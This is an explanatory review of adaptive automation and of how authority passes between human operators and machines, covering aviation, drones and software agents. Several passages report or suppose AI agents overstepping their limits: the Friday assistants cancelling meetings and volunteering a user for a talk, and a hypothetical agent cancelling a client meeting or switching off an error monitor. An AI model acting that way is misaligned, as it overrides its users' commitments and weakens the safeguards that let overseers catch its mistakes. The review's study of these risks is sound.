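A single fault can disable both the automation and the trigger meant to hand control to a human. Suppose a robot navigates by laser scanner and calls for human help when the scanner's readings become noisy. If the scanner freezes on its last clear reading, the noise disappears, so the trigger doesn't fire and the robot continues along what appears to be an open path. Checking a second reading doesn't help because it matches the first, and a dwell time only prolongs the mistake.

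The robot-health simulation avoided this problem on the uneven ground, and the shift worked, because Braun and colleagues gave the switching module advance information about the terrain that the robot's own software lacked. If the module had also assumed flat ground, it would have predicted a smooth ride and had no basis for favouring the operator's detour.

Designers can provide such a source by adding a different kind of sensor. A count of wheel turns, for example, would show that the robot was moving while the scanner's picture stayed the same. Two identical scanners would protect against a fault in one of them, but fog or a deliberate attack might affect both.

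Another precaution is to limit the system's authority when its data are doubtful. CODA attaches a confidence value to its estimate of the controller's mental state. If the estimate is missing or the confidence is too low, CODA can't use Proactive-Strong. It can still recommend tasks based on traffic and task load, or the designers can keep it in Manual.

This fallback handles missing data better than false data that looks plausible, because the fault that produces the false data may also make the confidence value too high. One of CODA's written rules moves it from Proactive-Light to Manual whenever the mental-state estimate becomes unavailable, even though the general description allows it to keep making recommendations. Under that rule, a loose sensor could stop the recommendations during a traffic peak, when the controller is busiest.

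### Comparing adaptive with fixed automation

Whether adaptive automation is worth the effort depends on what it replaces. An experiment that compares it only with manual work can't show whether people benefited from the adaptation or from automation itself. O'Hara and Higgins point out that a fair test also needs a group with fixed automation.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) included this comparison. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen from the aircraft, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles and responded to radio messages. They also had to notice when a map symbol moved.

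In some missions they had no automated help. In the fixed condition, a program began identifying targets for them halfway through. In the adaptive condition, the program started at the same point, but only if they had noticed fewer than half of the map changes by then. The first two rows below cover the second half of the missions.

| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
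| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive aid had the best average on every measure, but its lead over the fixed aid on the questions was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that adapting the aid brought benefits beyond those of automation alone.

The experiment's design makes that conclusion hard to accept. Most people did badly enough at noticing map changes to set off the trigger, so the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed condition. It isn't clear what caused the difference between the two conditions, but the trigger's selectivity can explain very little of it. The experiment gives much better evidence that the aid itself was useful.

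An older experiment by Hilburn and colleagues separated the conditions more clearly. Military air traffic controllers used a program that suggested how aircraft should descend. It was available all the time, only in heavy traffic or only in light traffic. Judging by pupil size and heart rate, the controllers' workload was lowest when they had the program only in heavy traffic, not when they had it all the time.

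The kind of help also matters. Taylor and colleagues had students drive a simulated ground vehicle while looking for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive help worked better than fixed help when it suited the mental demands of the task, but mismatched help was much less effective and sometimes increased workload, which the researchers attributed to distraction.

Tests of triggers based on workload sensors are still uncommon. Of the 75 studies that Das and colleagues reviewed, 64 proposed a system that would adapt to the person's workload, but only seven tested one with people while it was running. In one of the seven, 24 people used a driving simulator that adjusted its steering assistance according to where they looked and how hard they turned the wheel. The drivers reported lower workload and stayed in their lane better than with assistance that did not adapt.

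### What happens when the automation degrades

The experiments above mostly concern a busy operator and a working machine. Adverse conditions often impair the machine too, and O'Hara and Higgins looked specifically for evidence about this.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found in an analysis of 18 studies that more automation improves the joint performance of people and machines in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails. The out-of-the-loop problem is the likely cause of the worse performance during failures. Adaptive automation might reduce this problem by using a high level of automation only when needed and keeping people involved the rest of the time.

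O'Hara and Higgins found only one study that specifically tested this idea. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people who were not professional pilots carry out simulated flight tasks while a computer monitored the engines. Participants in two groups periodically took over the monitoring, while in a third group the computer always did it. At some point the automated monitoring failed. People were about 66% better at detecting the failure after a period of monitoring the engines themselves.

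This result is encouraging, but triggers may have little to do with it. One group switched control on a fixed schedule. The other followed the same schedule, except that the computer took the task back only if the person was doing it badly. O'Hara and Higgins do not count scheduled changes as adaptive automation, because a fixed schedule does not respond to the situation. The study may show only that practice helps, in which case a fixed schedule would work as well as a sophisticated trigger.

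O'Hara and Higgins tentatively conclude that adaptive automation helps people detect failures and recover from them. They found no study of partial degradation, where a system keeps working but less well, as with a noisy scanner or a slow radio link. Such problems may be harder to notice than a complete breakdown. Most of the research they reviewed used simple simulations and students with little training, so the results may not apply to professional crews in a nuclear control room.

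### The combined results

Pooling the results of many studies could give a firmer answer than any of these experiments alone. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, conducted a meta-analysis of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with positive values favouring adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Approximate *g* | 95% confidence interval |
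|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduced workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of the comparison group, and a *g* of 0.50 raises that to 69%. These would be useful gains, but they don't guarantee that any particular system will help.

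The table's precision is misleading, however. Johnson gives the estimates as approximate, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side, which is surprising for outcomes measured in different ways. Johnson says the paper will report how much the results vary between studies, but it does not. Its reference list has only 22 entries, some of which are not experiments, so readers can't identify the 35 studies or check the calculations.

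Another problem is that some people in the comparison groups had fixed automation and others had none. O'Hara and Higgins expect adaptive automation to involve less work than doing everything by hand, but more than fixed automation, because people have to keep up with the changes. Hilburn's experiment shows that it can sometimes involve less work than fixed automation too. An average over both comparisons can't show how much of the benefit comes from adapting. Johnson also includes systems in which the user orders the shift, so the averages do not measure automatic triggers alone.

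Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state worked best, followed by those based on events, while those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. The paper does not give separate figures for the three types. The ranking is plausible, since performance triggers act late and some operators find it stressful that the machine may take over when they make a mistake. But many state-based triggers need the workload sensors that Das and colleagues found to be less accurate with new users.

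The safety result needs the most caution. Laboratory studies can rarely measure accident rates, so most of the studies used substitutes, such as how well people understood the situation or how they responded to a simulated failure. Those measures are relevant to safety, but a *g* of 0.30 on them does not show how many accidents adaptive automation would prevent, or how many its mistaken shifts might cause.

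## Who may order the shift

A trigger can detect that control should shift, but a person or machine needs the authority to shift it, and this authority is separate from the authority to do the task.

Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, describe three rights that a person or a robot can hold over something they share, such as the robot's steering:

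- Access is the right to use the steering when the other party is not using it.
- Preemption is the right to take it while the other party is using it.
- A control guarantee means that the other party can't take it back.

Mercier and colleagues call the criteria for granting or withdrawing these rights "meta-authority". If both parties have only access, each has to wait for the other to release control, whereas if both can preempt, they can take the steering from each other indefinitely.

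Inagaki describes a struggle of that kind before the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot decided to land anyway and pushed the controls to descend, and the autopilot countered with a stronger command to climb. The pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it, so the right to overrule the autopilot was of little use because the pilot did not manage to exercise it in time.

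Similarly, an operator may not give up control even when the machine has the right to take it. Mercier and colleagues had 14 people drive a robot remotely to identify a target. While they were busy, the researchers faked a battery failure that made the robot start returning to base. Three signs on the screen showed the change, but ten of the 14 kept trying to identify the target. In a second experiment with 12 people, the computer replaced the camera view for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Ten of the 12 gave up control at once.

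The message also blocked the view they needed for their task, so the interruption may have helped as much as the words. The other two understood the message but thought the battery would last a little longer. Better communication could not settle their disagreement with the robot over when to leave.

### The human's final word

Charles Billings and David Woods, who studied automation in aviation, held that a human operator must keep final authority over it. In Inagaki's account of this principle, only the operator may decide when and how to reallocate a function. Applied strictly, this principle limits automation to level 5 on the ten-level scale, where the machine needs human approval before acting.

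One argument for the principle is that computers fail. If a computer can order a shift, the operator has to watch for mistaken shifts as well as do the original work. Another is that the operator may have to answer for the result of a shift they did not choose.

In 1988 Rouse, whose work at Illinois had helped start research on adaptive automation, objected that people need help most when they have little attention to spare for requesting it. Someone who could instruct and monitor an aid "would probably be able to perform the task with little or no aiding". Rouse concluded that the aid would sometimes have to start the shift itself.

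This argument depends on how much work the request takes. Explaining a task to a computer and checking the result may take as much effort as doing the task, but pressing a button to engage an autopilot does not. Operators can also give instructions in advance. An Aegis crew that activates the ship's doctrines before an attack doesn't have to explain anything to the computer once the attack begins.

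The case for Rouse's conclusion is stronger when people don't know they need help. A disoriented pilot who believes the aircraft is level may have attention to spare but see no reason to press the button, and an unconscious pilot can't press it.

The human-authority principle also rests on the doubtful premises that the operator is conscious, reachable and aware that there is a decision to make. The operator still has the burden of monitoring, because if only they can order a shift, they have to keep watching for the right moment.

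Asking for approval also takes time. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator, in which either the operator or the automation had to close a valve. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes it, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where it acts and then informs the person, produced the least mental workload. Level 5, where it acts only if the person approves, was best on neither measure. The operators and their workload were simulated, so these results are only model predictions.

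"Final authority" can also mean either that only the human can start a shift or that the human can reverse any shift the machine starts. The second meaning is compatible with Rouse's argument, provided the human can reverse the shift quickly enough.

### What the experiments found

In the 1990s, several teams tested these ideas with people who had to do several jobs at once, such as managing resources, monitoring a system and keeping a moving pointer on target. Inagaki summarises four of these studies, two of which favour leaving the shift to people:

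- Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) had people do everything by hand, gave the tracking job to automation, or let people choose when to automate it. People managed resources more efficiently when they could choose.
- Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues (1993) compared automation that waited for human approval with automation that engaged by itself. They found a slight cost when the computer started the shift.

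The other two point the opposite way:

- Harris, Goernert and colleagues (1994) found that shifts started by people might be less beneficial than shifts started by the computer when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly.
- Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired people were less likely to engage automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

The findings don't necessarily conflict. People may choose well when they are fresh and can see the work building up, but badly when they are tired or the change is sudden. This pattern would follow from Rouse's argument.

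The evidence for it is thin, though. Only two of the four studies directly compared shifts started by people with those started by a computer, and both found modest differences. Hancock and colleagues compared choice with fixed arrangements, so their experiment shows that choice was useful but not that people choose better than a computer would. Experimenters can also schedule the surges in workload, so they may be able to give the computer a better trigger than it would have in real use, where it could easily lose its advantage by starting shifts at the wrong times.

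### Asking, waiting and buying time

A machine can ask a human to decide, wait for a while, and act on its own if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. They developed the idea after simpler rules caused trouble in their own office.

Researchers at the University of Southern California used software assistants named Friday, one for each person, to reschedule meetings, find presenters and order lunch. Each Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make and which to leave to the user. At first, Friday waited indefinitely for the user's answer, even while the other attendees were waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself.

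This helped but led to some failures. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, and another wrongly cancelled the weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

A transfer-of-control strategy can include several steps. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, *H*(5)*A* means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A step marked *D* changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. In *HDA*, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and finally decides by itself.

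Comparing strategies requires the value of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, and the cost of waiting. If the agent asks the human and takes the decision back after *T* minutes, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

where *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, *p*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *W*(*t*) is the total cost of waiting until then, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by *T*. The first term covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

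Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average reply takes ten minutes. After *t* minutes, waiting reduces the value by 0.05*t* a minute, because people become more annoyed the longer they wait.

Waiting one more minute gives roughly a 0.1 chance of gaining 10 − 6 = 4, which is worth 0.4. The agent should keep waiting until another minute costs that much:

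0.05*t* = 0.1 × 4, so *t* = 8 minutes.

| How long the agent waits | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 6.00 |
| 5 minutes | 7.12 |
| 8 minutes | 7.25 |
| 20 minutes | 6.49 |
| Until the human replies, however long that takes | 5.00 |

The exact time limit matters little here, since waiting five minutes is almost as good as waiting eight. Having no limit is worse than never asking. The table leaves out the harm of interrupting the person, so asking is worthwhile only if that harm is less than 1.25, the difference between 7.25 and 6.

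A single limit on waiting works badly when circumstances vary. Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer a message at their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should wait 16 minutes for the person at the workstation but only 80 seconds for the person with the handheld, because each minute of waiting is more likely to bring a reply from the workstation.

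The agent should also wait longer when its own decision would be poor. If the decision were worth 1 instead of 6, the limit would rise from 8 to 18 minutes. This helps explain why a five-minute limit worked for routine meetings but could cause harm when Friday was likely to make a serious mistake.

The answer also depends on how the cost of waiting grows. If each minute cost a steady 0.3 and was expected to bring 0.4, the agent should wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that has handed over a decision should not take it back if the cost of waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant.

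The chance of a reply probably does not stay constant under adverse conditions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that jamming has already cut the link. Each minute without a reply makes this more likely, so the agent in the example should wait only about five and a half minutes instead of eight. Overload can also shorten the wait if it makes the human's decision worse. Friday's software treated any answer from a user as correct.

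Buying time can be better than either waiting or acting. If the agent postpones the meeting after eight minutes and everyone's patience resets, it is back where it began, with an expected value of 7.25 from that point instead of 6, so postponing is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 1.25. But the same calculation then justifies another postponement eight minutes later, and so on, which is how a meeting can move 50 times. Scerri and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for each repeated delay in the new software and did not allow a fourth postponement.

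They also let users limit the agent's right to take control. For instance, a user could forbid Friday to act alone in the five minutes before a meeting, or to move a meeting to lunchtime. The software then looked for the best strategy within those limits and avoided steps that might lead to a forbidden one. Such limits answer part of Rouse's objection because users can set them when they have time to think, but users have to foresee the situations that matter.

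Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday ordered at least half of the delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that it consistently made sensible decisions, but the users were from their own group, and they did not run a controlled comparison with the earlier version. Their report is better evidence that people could live with such a system than of how much they gained from it.

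### Taking control from a pilot

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is the hardest case for the human-authority principle because a fighter pilot heading for the ground may have only seconds to live. The computer is allowed to take control from a pilot who has not asked for help and may not want it.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If the path meets the terrain, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The pilot does not have to act but, as Defence Blog notes, can override the system.

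The waiting rule helps explain this design. While there is still room to pull up, waiting does almost no harm, and the pilot may have a good reason to fly low. Waiting past the last chance to recover would destroy the aircraft and probably kill the pilot. The computer should therefore leave the pilot in control until that last chance and then act without asking. It can overrule the pilot's current commands, but only for one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds.

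Some of Auto-GCAS's rescues involved pilots who could not have requested them. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports the 2016 recovery of an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a 2020 case in which a conscious F-22 pilot was concentrating on a display in poor visibility and did not notice that the jet had rolled almost upside down. The jet was descending at about 600 miles an hour when the computer took over, and was about 2,600 feet above the ground by the time it had recovered.

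Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that the system, which the company developed, had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to put it on Super Hornets and Growlers, the trade magazine Aviation Week reports.

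Counting a rescue requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. The Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 rescues to Auto GCAS, but Lockheed Martin accepts only the one in 2020. In one of the disputed cases, the computer gave a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft without automatic control. The warning may well have saved the pilot's life, but it is not evidence that giving the computer authority to take control was necessary.

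A count of rescues also leaves out unnecessary interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The flight tests are more reassuring about unnecessary interventions. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. But test pilots fly planned manoeuvres with working equipment. The F-35 version relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL. If an enemy interfered with the GPS signal, the computer could miss a real hill or pull up to avoid one that was somewhere else.

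Despite these gaps, the evidence justifies rejecting a rule that only the human may start a shift, because the computer's intervention cannot leave an unconscious pilot worse off. The evidence gives much weaker support for letting machines start shifts elsewhere. Few jobs have such a clear danger, let the machine wait so late to act, and have a single response that is nearly always right.

Civil aviation has a milder version of the same arrangement. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its Garmin Autoland system engaged by itself when the pressure fell too far. The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The aviation magazine AIN (2026) reports that they decided to leave the system on, and it landed the aircraft. Low cabin pressure was an imperfect sign that the pilots needed help, but they could easily have corrected the mistake by taking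 back control.

### When an AI agent decides whether to ask

AI agents have to make such choices during ordinary office work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) lists an agent's options as acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing or transferring control. It recommends extending transfer-of-control strategies to cover an agent's permissions, the uncertain effects of its tools and whether the agent can undo an action.

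An assistant with access to its user's calendar and email can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting. Asking about everything would save the user little work, but if the assistant asks too rarely, it will eventually do something the user would have forbidden.

People who give instructions usually specify a result but say much less about who may decide how to reach it. A user who writes "clear my Thursday afternoon" may mean that the agent should move whatever is easy to move and report the rest, but an agent could read the message as permission to cancel a client meeting. Someone who tells an agent to stop a stream of error messages probably wants it to fix the fault, not switch off the monitor that detects it. In both cases the agent's account may allow the action, so it has access, in Mercier's terms, but the user never gave it the right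 to overrule an existing commitment or safeguard.

The waiting rule does not solve this problem and can make it worse. It shows when acting has a higher expected value than waiting, but that does not give the agent permission to act. It also relies on the agent's estimate of its own judgment, so an overconfident agent gives people less time to stop it. In the earlier example, an agent that valued its decision at 9 instead of 6 would wait two minutes instead of eight.

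A safer arrangement keeps the right to expand the agent's authority separate from the task instructions. The agent could hand a decision back whenever it was unsure, but could take on a new kind of decision only if the user had explicitly granted that right. For payments, deletions and changes to safeguards, the agent would not act if the user did not respond. Mirsky and colleagues likewise want users to be able to limit an agent's tools and the scope of its task without specifying every action, and they argue that greater autonomy is no substitute for respecting those limits.

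An agent that may not treat its user's silence as approval will sometimes miss a deadline while the user is asleep, and frequent requests for approval are a burden. Handing back a decision can also cause trouble if the agent has already begun to act. If an assistant stops halfway through rearranging a week of meetings, some invitations will have been sent, others cancelled, and several people will be waiting for replies. The user can decide again, but may not have the time or knowledge to sort out the calendar.

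## The information that authority frameworks leave out

A user who gets back a half-rearranged calendar has full authority over the week but may not know what the assistant has already done. A general criticism of adaptive autonomy starts from this kind of gap:

- An authority framework specifies who may decide and when that right moves.
- Deciding well requires information about the situation.
- Under adverse conditions, much of that information reaches the human through the machine.
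- A human can therefore hold the right to decide without having control over the decision.

Most of the schemes described so far, including the ten-level scale, the triggers, and the rights of access and preemption, determine who may act. In the worked example of the waiting rule, the human's decision was worth 10 whether the person had followed the situation all day or had only just been contacted.

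How much of an operator's information comes through the machine depends heavily on the job. A pilot in clear weather can look out of the window, but the operator of a distant drone sees only what its sensors and software deliver. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes this problem for drone swarms in disaster response. Software combines, filters and scores the data before anyone sees them. It may highlight a survivor's body heat while reducing an uncertain area to an average score. Smoke, darkness and distance make operators more dependent on this picture and can also make it less reliable.

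### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate.

A subordinate can have real authority without formal authority if they know much more than their superior and want roughly the same things. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but an uninformed change to the subordinate's proposal would probably make matters worse, so the superior "rubber-stamps" it.

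In the model, the superior learns what every option is worth with probability *p*, and the subordinate does so with probability *q*. An informed superior picks the best option, worth *B*. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, which is worth *αB* on average, where *α* measures how closely their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The superior's expected payoff is

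*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB* − the cost of becoming informed

The model also applies to an operator supervising a machine. Suppose the operator can properly examine 20 cases an hour, and the machine finds a suitable action in 90% of cases.

| | Quiet hour | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that need a decision | 25 | 200 |
| Operator examines the case and decides | 80% | 10% |
| Operator approves the machine's proposal unexamined | 18% | 81% |
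| Neither knows what to do | 2% | 9% |

The operator has the same formal authority in both columns, but during the attack the machine effectively makes most of the decisions. This can happen even if the operator is neither lazy nor careless, because in the model, approving unexamined proposals is the best policy as long as they do more good than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, and these are also common reasons for adopting adaptive autonomy.

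A machine has no career interests, so *α* has to stand for how well its choices serve the operator's purpose. An enemy who feeds false data to the sensors lowers *α*. An operator who can't detect this will keep approving the machine's proposals after it no longer makes sense to approve them.

The operator may also be worse off than the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, because the superior can investigate independently. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. If a screen labels a radar track "hostile" and the operator cannot see the evidence, the label is soft information.

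The same rule can give people different amounts of real authority. Inagaki notes that pilots may disregard a collision-avoidance command when they are definitely sure it is wrong. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may be sure, but a pilot in cloud usually can't be.

### Why people stop keeping track

Giving a machine authority can also change how much the human knows. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the economic model to an employer who must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI learns the best option with probability *r*, without effort. The employee has to work to learn which option is best, and weighs the effort against the chance that it will matter.

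In a simple version of the model, the probability that the employee becomes informed is 1 − *r* if the AI has the final say, and 1 − *βr* if the employee has it. Here *β* is how much the employee gains from the AI's preferred option, as a fraction of what their own favourite would bring. With *β* at 0.5, the results are:

| Reliability of the AI | Employee informed when the AI has the final say | Employee informed when the employee has it |
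|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% |

Employees stay better informed when they have the final say, but even then they make less effort as the AI improves, because they can fall back on it. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel" and conclude that an employer may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than with the best one available.

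The important cases for adaptive autonomy are the ones where the AI fails and the human has to take over. With a 90% reliable AI in charge, the employee in this example would know what to do in only one failure out of ten.

These figures come from a theoretical model, not from observing people. The model assumes people weigh costs and benefits before deciding how much attention to pay. A pilot whose own life is at stake has a stronger reason to stay informed than a manager sorting job applications.

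Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem suggest that people still lose track of the situation. The previously mentioned analysis of 18 studies, which found that automation helps in routine operation but hurts when it fails, also examined where the harm is greatest.

The analysis scored each study from −1 to 1 on each outcome. A score of 1 means the outcome consistently improved as automation increased, and −1 means it consistently worsened. Scores averaged 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Awareness of the situation averaged −0.29, though the findings were mixed: five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

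The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these studies, routine performance averaged 0.68 and performance after a breakdown averaged −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep up with the situation.

The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six studies in the table of individual results measured manual performance after a breakdown, with scores of −0.82 and −1. These two results are good evidence that the boundary deserves attention, but they are too few to establish how harmful crossing it is.

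### What a person needs when control arrives

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, found that surprised pilots often ask what the automation is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. Someone taking over from a machine needs answers to those questions and some others:

- **The state of the world.** An operator taking over a vehicle needs to know where it is, how fast it is moving, what is in its way and how much time remains to act.
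- **The state of the machine.** This includes its current mode, what it is tracking, which parts have failed and which actions it has already begun.
- **The reason for the shift.** If the machine returns control because the operator's workload has fallen, the operator can probably carry on as before. If it does so because a sensor has failed, the operator should stop relying on that sensor.
- **What the machine has filtered out.** It may have suppressed alarms, discarded possible actions or hidden conflicting readings.

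The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, France, shows how much can depend on the state of the machine. The pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had commanded the computer to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, that angle corresponds to about 875 feet a minute, so the commanded descent would be nearly four times as fast. The pilots were unaware of the difference, although Inagaki notes that the cockpit displays contained clues to it.

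The reason for a shift in authority can be especially unclear when the trigger is a signal from the operator's body. Longo warns of "asymmetric transparency", in which the machine gathers more and more data about the operator, who may not know which measurement caused the shift or how to contest it.

Filtering is harder to notice, because a blank part of a screen may mean that nothing is there or that the software has removed something. Silencing the fire bell during takeoff is a sensible filter, and pilots can learn the rule behind it. Operators would find it much harder to allow for a filter whose rules change with their estimated workload.

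### When driver and car follow different vehicles

Inagaki's example of adaptive cruise control shows how a small gap in information can cause a crash. The system keeps a car at a set distance behind the vehicle ahead, car A. Car C then cuts in between them. The driver sees C and assumes the system has detected it too, but the system is still following A.

Inagaki describes each situation with a pair (*X*, *Y*), where *X* is the vehicle the system is following and *Y* is the vehicle the driver thinks it is following. Here the pair is (A, C). A dash means the system has lost its target, perhaps on a sharp bend. Any of the pairs below could lead to a collision.

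| Pair | How a collision could happen |
|---|---|
| (A, C) | The driver waits for the car to brake for C, but it does not |
| (C, A) | The car slows for C, and the driver, who has not noticed C, presses the accelerator |
| (–, A) | The car speeds up after losing A, while the driver expects it to keep its distance |
| (–, C) | The driver expects the car to slow down for C, but it speeds up |
| (C, C) | The driver and the system agree, but C has cut in too close |

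The harm in the (A, C) case comes from lost time. Suppose C cuts in 25 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower than the car. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres before the car matches C's speed. The driver must therefore start braking within about 1.9 seconds.

A driver who knows at once that the system has missed C and takes one second to react avoids it with almost nine metres to spare. If the driver first waits one second for the car to brake, they begin braking after two seconds, with only five metres left, and the car hits C.

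The driver has full authority to brake throughout this example, so a framework that specified only who may control the speed would not reveal the problem. Showing the driver a picture of the vehicle that the system is following would be enough to reveal the mismatch.

Inagaki recommends using a fault tree, a diagram that traces each dangerous pair back to the events that could produce it. For example, the (A, C) pair occurs only if the sensor misses C and the driver believes the sensor detected it. Designers can then look for ways to prevent either event. To use this method, they have to examine what the driver believes as well as what the machine does.

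### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the official French accident investigation, the captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 and two copilots remained at the controls.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings had become inconsistent. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which computers prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The copilots did not control the flight path. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

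The transfer of authority worked. The automation had lost data it needed, the trigger detected the problem, and the pilots received control immediately. But the handover did not give them a clear account of the situation. They had to attend to several messages and alarms at once, and the BEA found that they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for dealing with it.

Some of the guidance they received was also misleading. The flight director is a command display, with crossbars that show a pilot how to move the controls to reach a desired flight path. According to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), the crossbars disappeared after the autopilot disconnected, then came back several times. The investigators found that the crossbars prompted the pilot to raise the nose, which was the wrong response in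 an aircraft close to stalling.

The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director, but neither copilot called for the procedure. The returning crossbars may also have suggested that the system behind them was working again. A status display showing that the speed readings disagreed and the guidance was therefore unreliable would have been more useful than guidance that came and went.

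The stall warning also had a hidden filter. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot lowered the nose, those data became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action could appear to cause the problem.

Lack of training contributed to the accident, as did poor information. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. Better-trained pilots might have recognised the stall from the nose position, the loss of altitude and the stall warning. The flight recorders can't show how much the pilot attended to the crossbars, so the crossbars' influence is an inference.

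The accident is still strong evidence for the criticism of authority frameworks, because the handover would count as a success if only the transfer of authority were recorded. The pilots had undisputed authority to fly the aircraft for more than four minutes, but they never understood what it was doing.

### When software selects what a commander sees

Military software can shape a decision even if control never shifts. The Royal Australian Air Force warns in teaching material that AI can reduce a commander's choices by filtering the options beforehand. At level 3 on the ten-level scale, a computer narrows the possible actions to a few and the human picks one, so the human can't choose an action the computer has removed.

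Human approval provides less protection if the reviewer depends on the same information as the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a way to measure this by comparing how often a checker misses the machine's own errors with how often the checker misses unrelated errors planted as a test. The paper concerns software security, but the same calculation works for other kinds of review.

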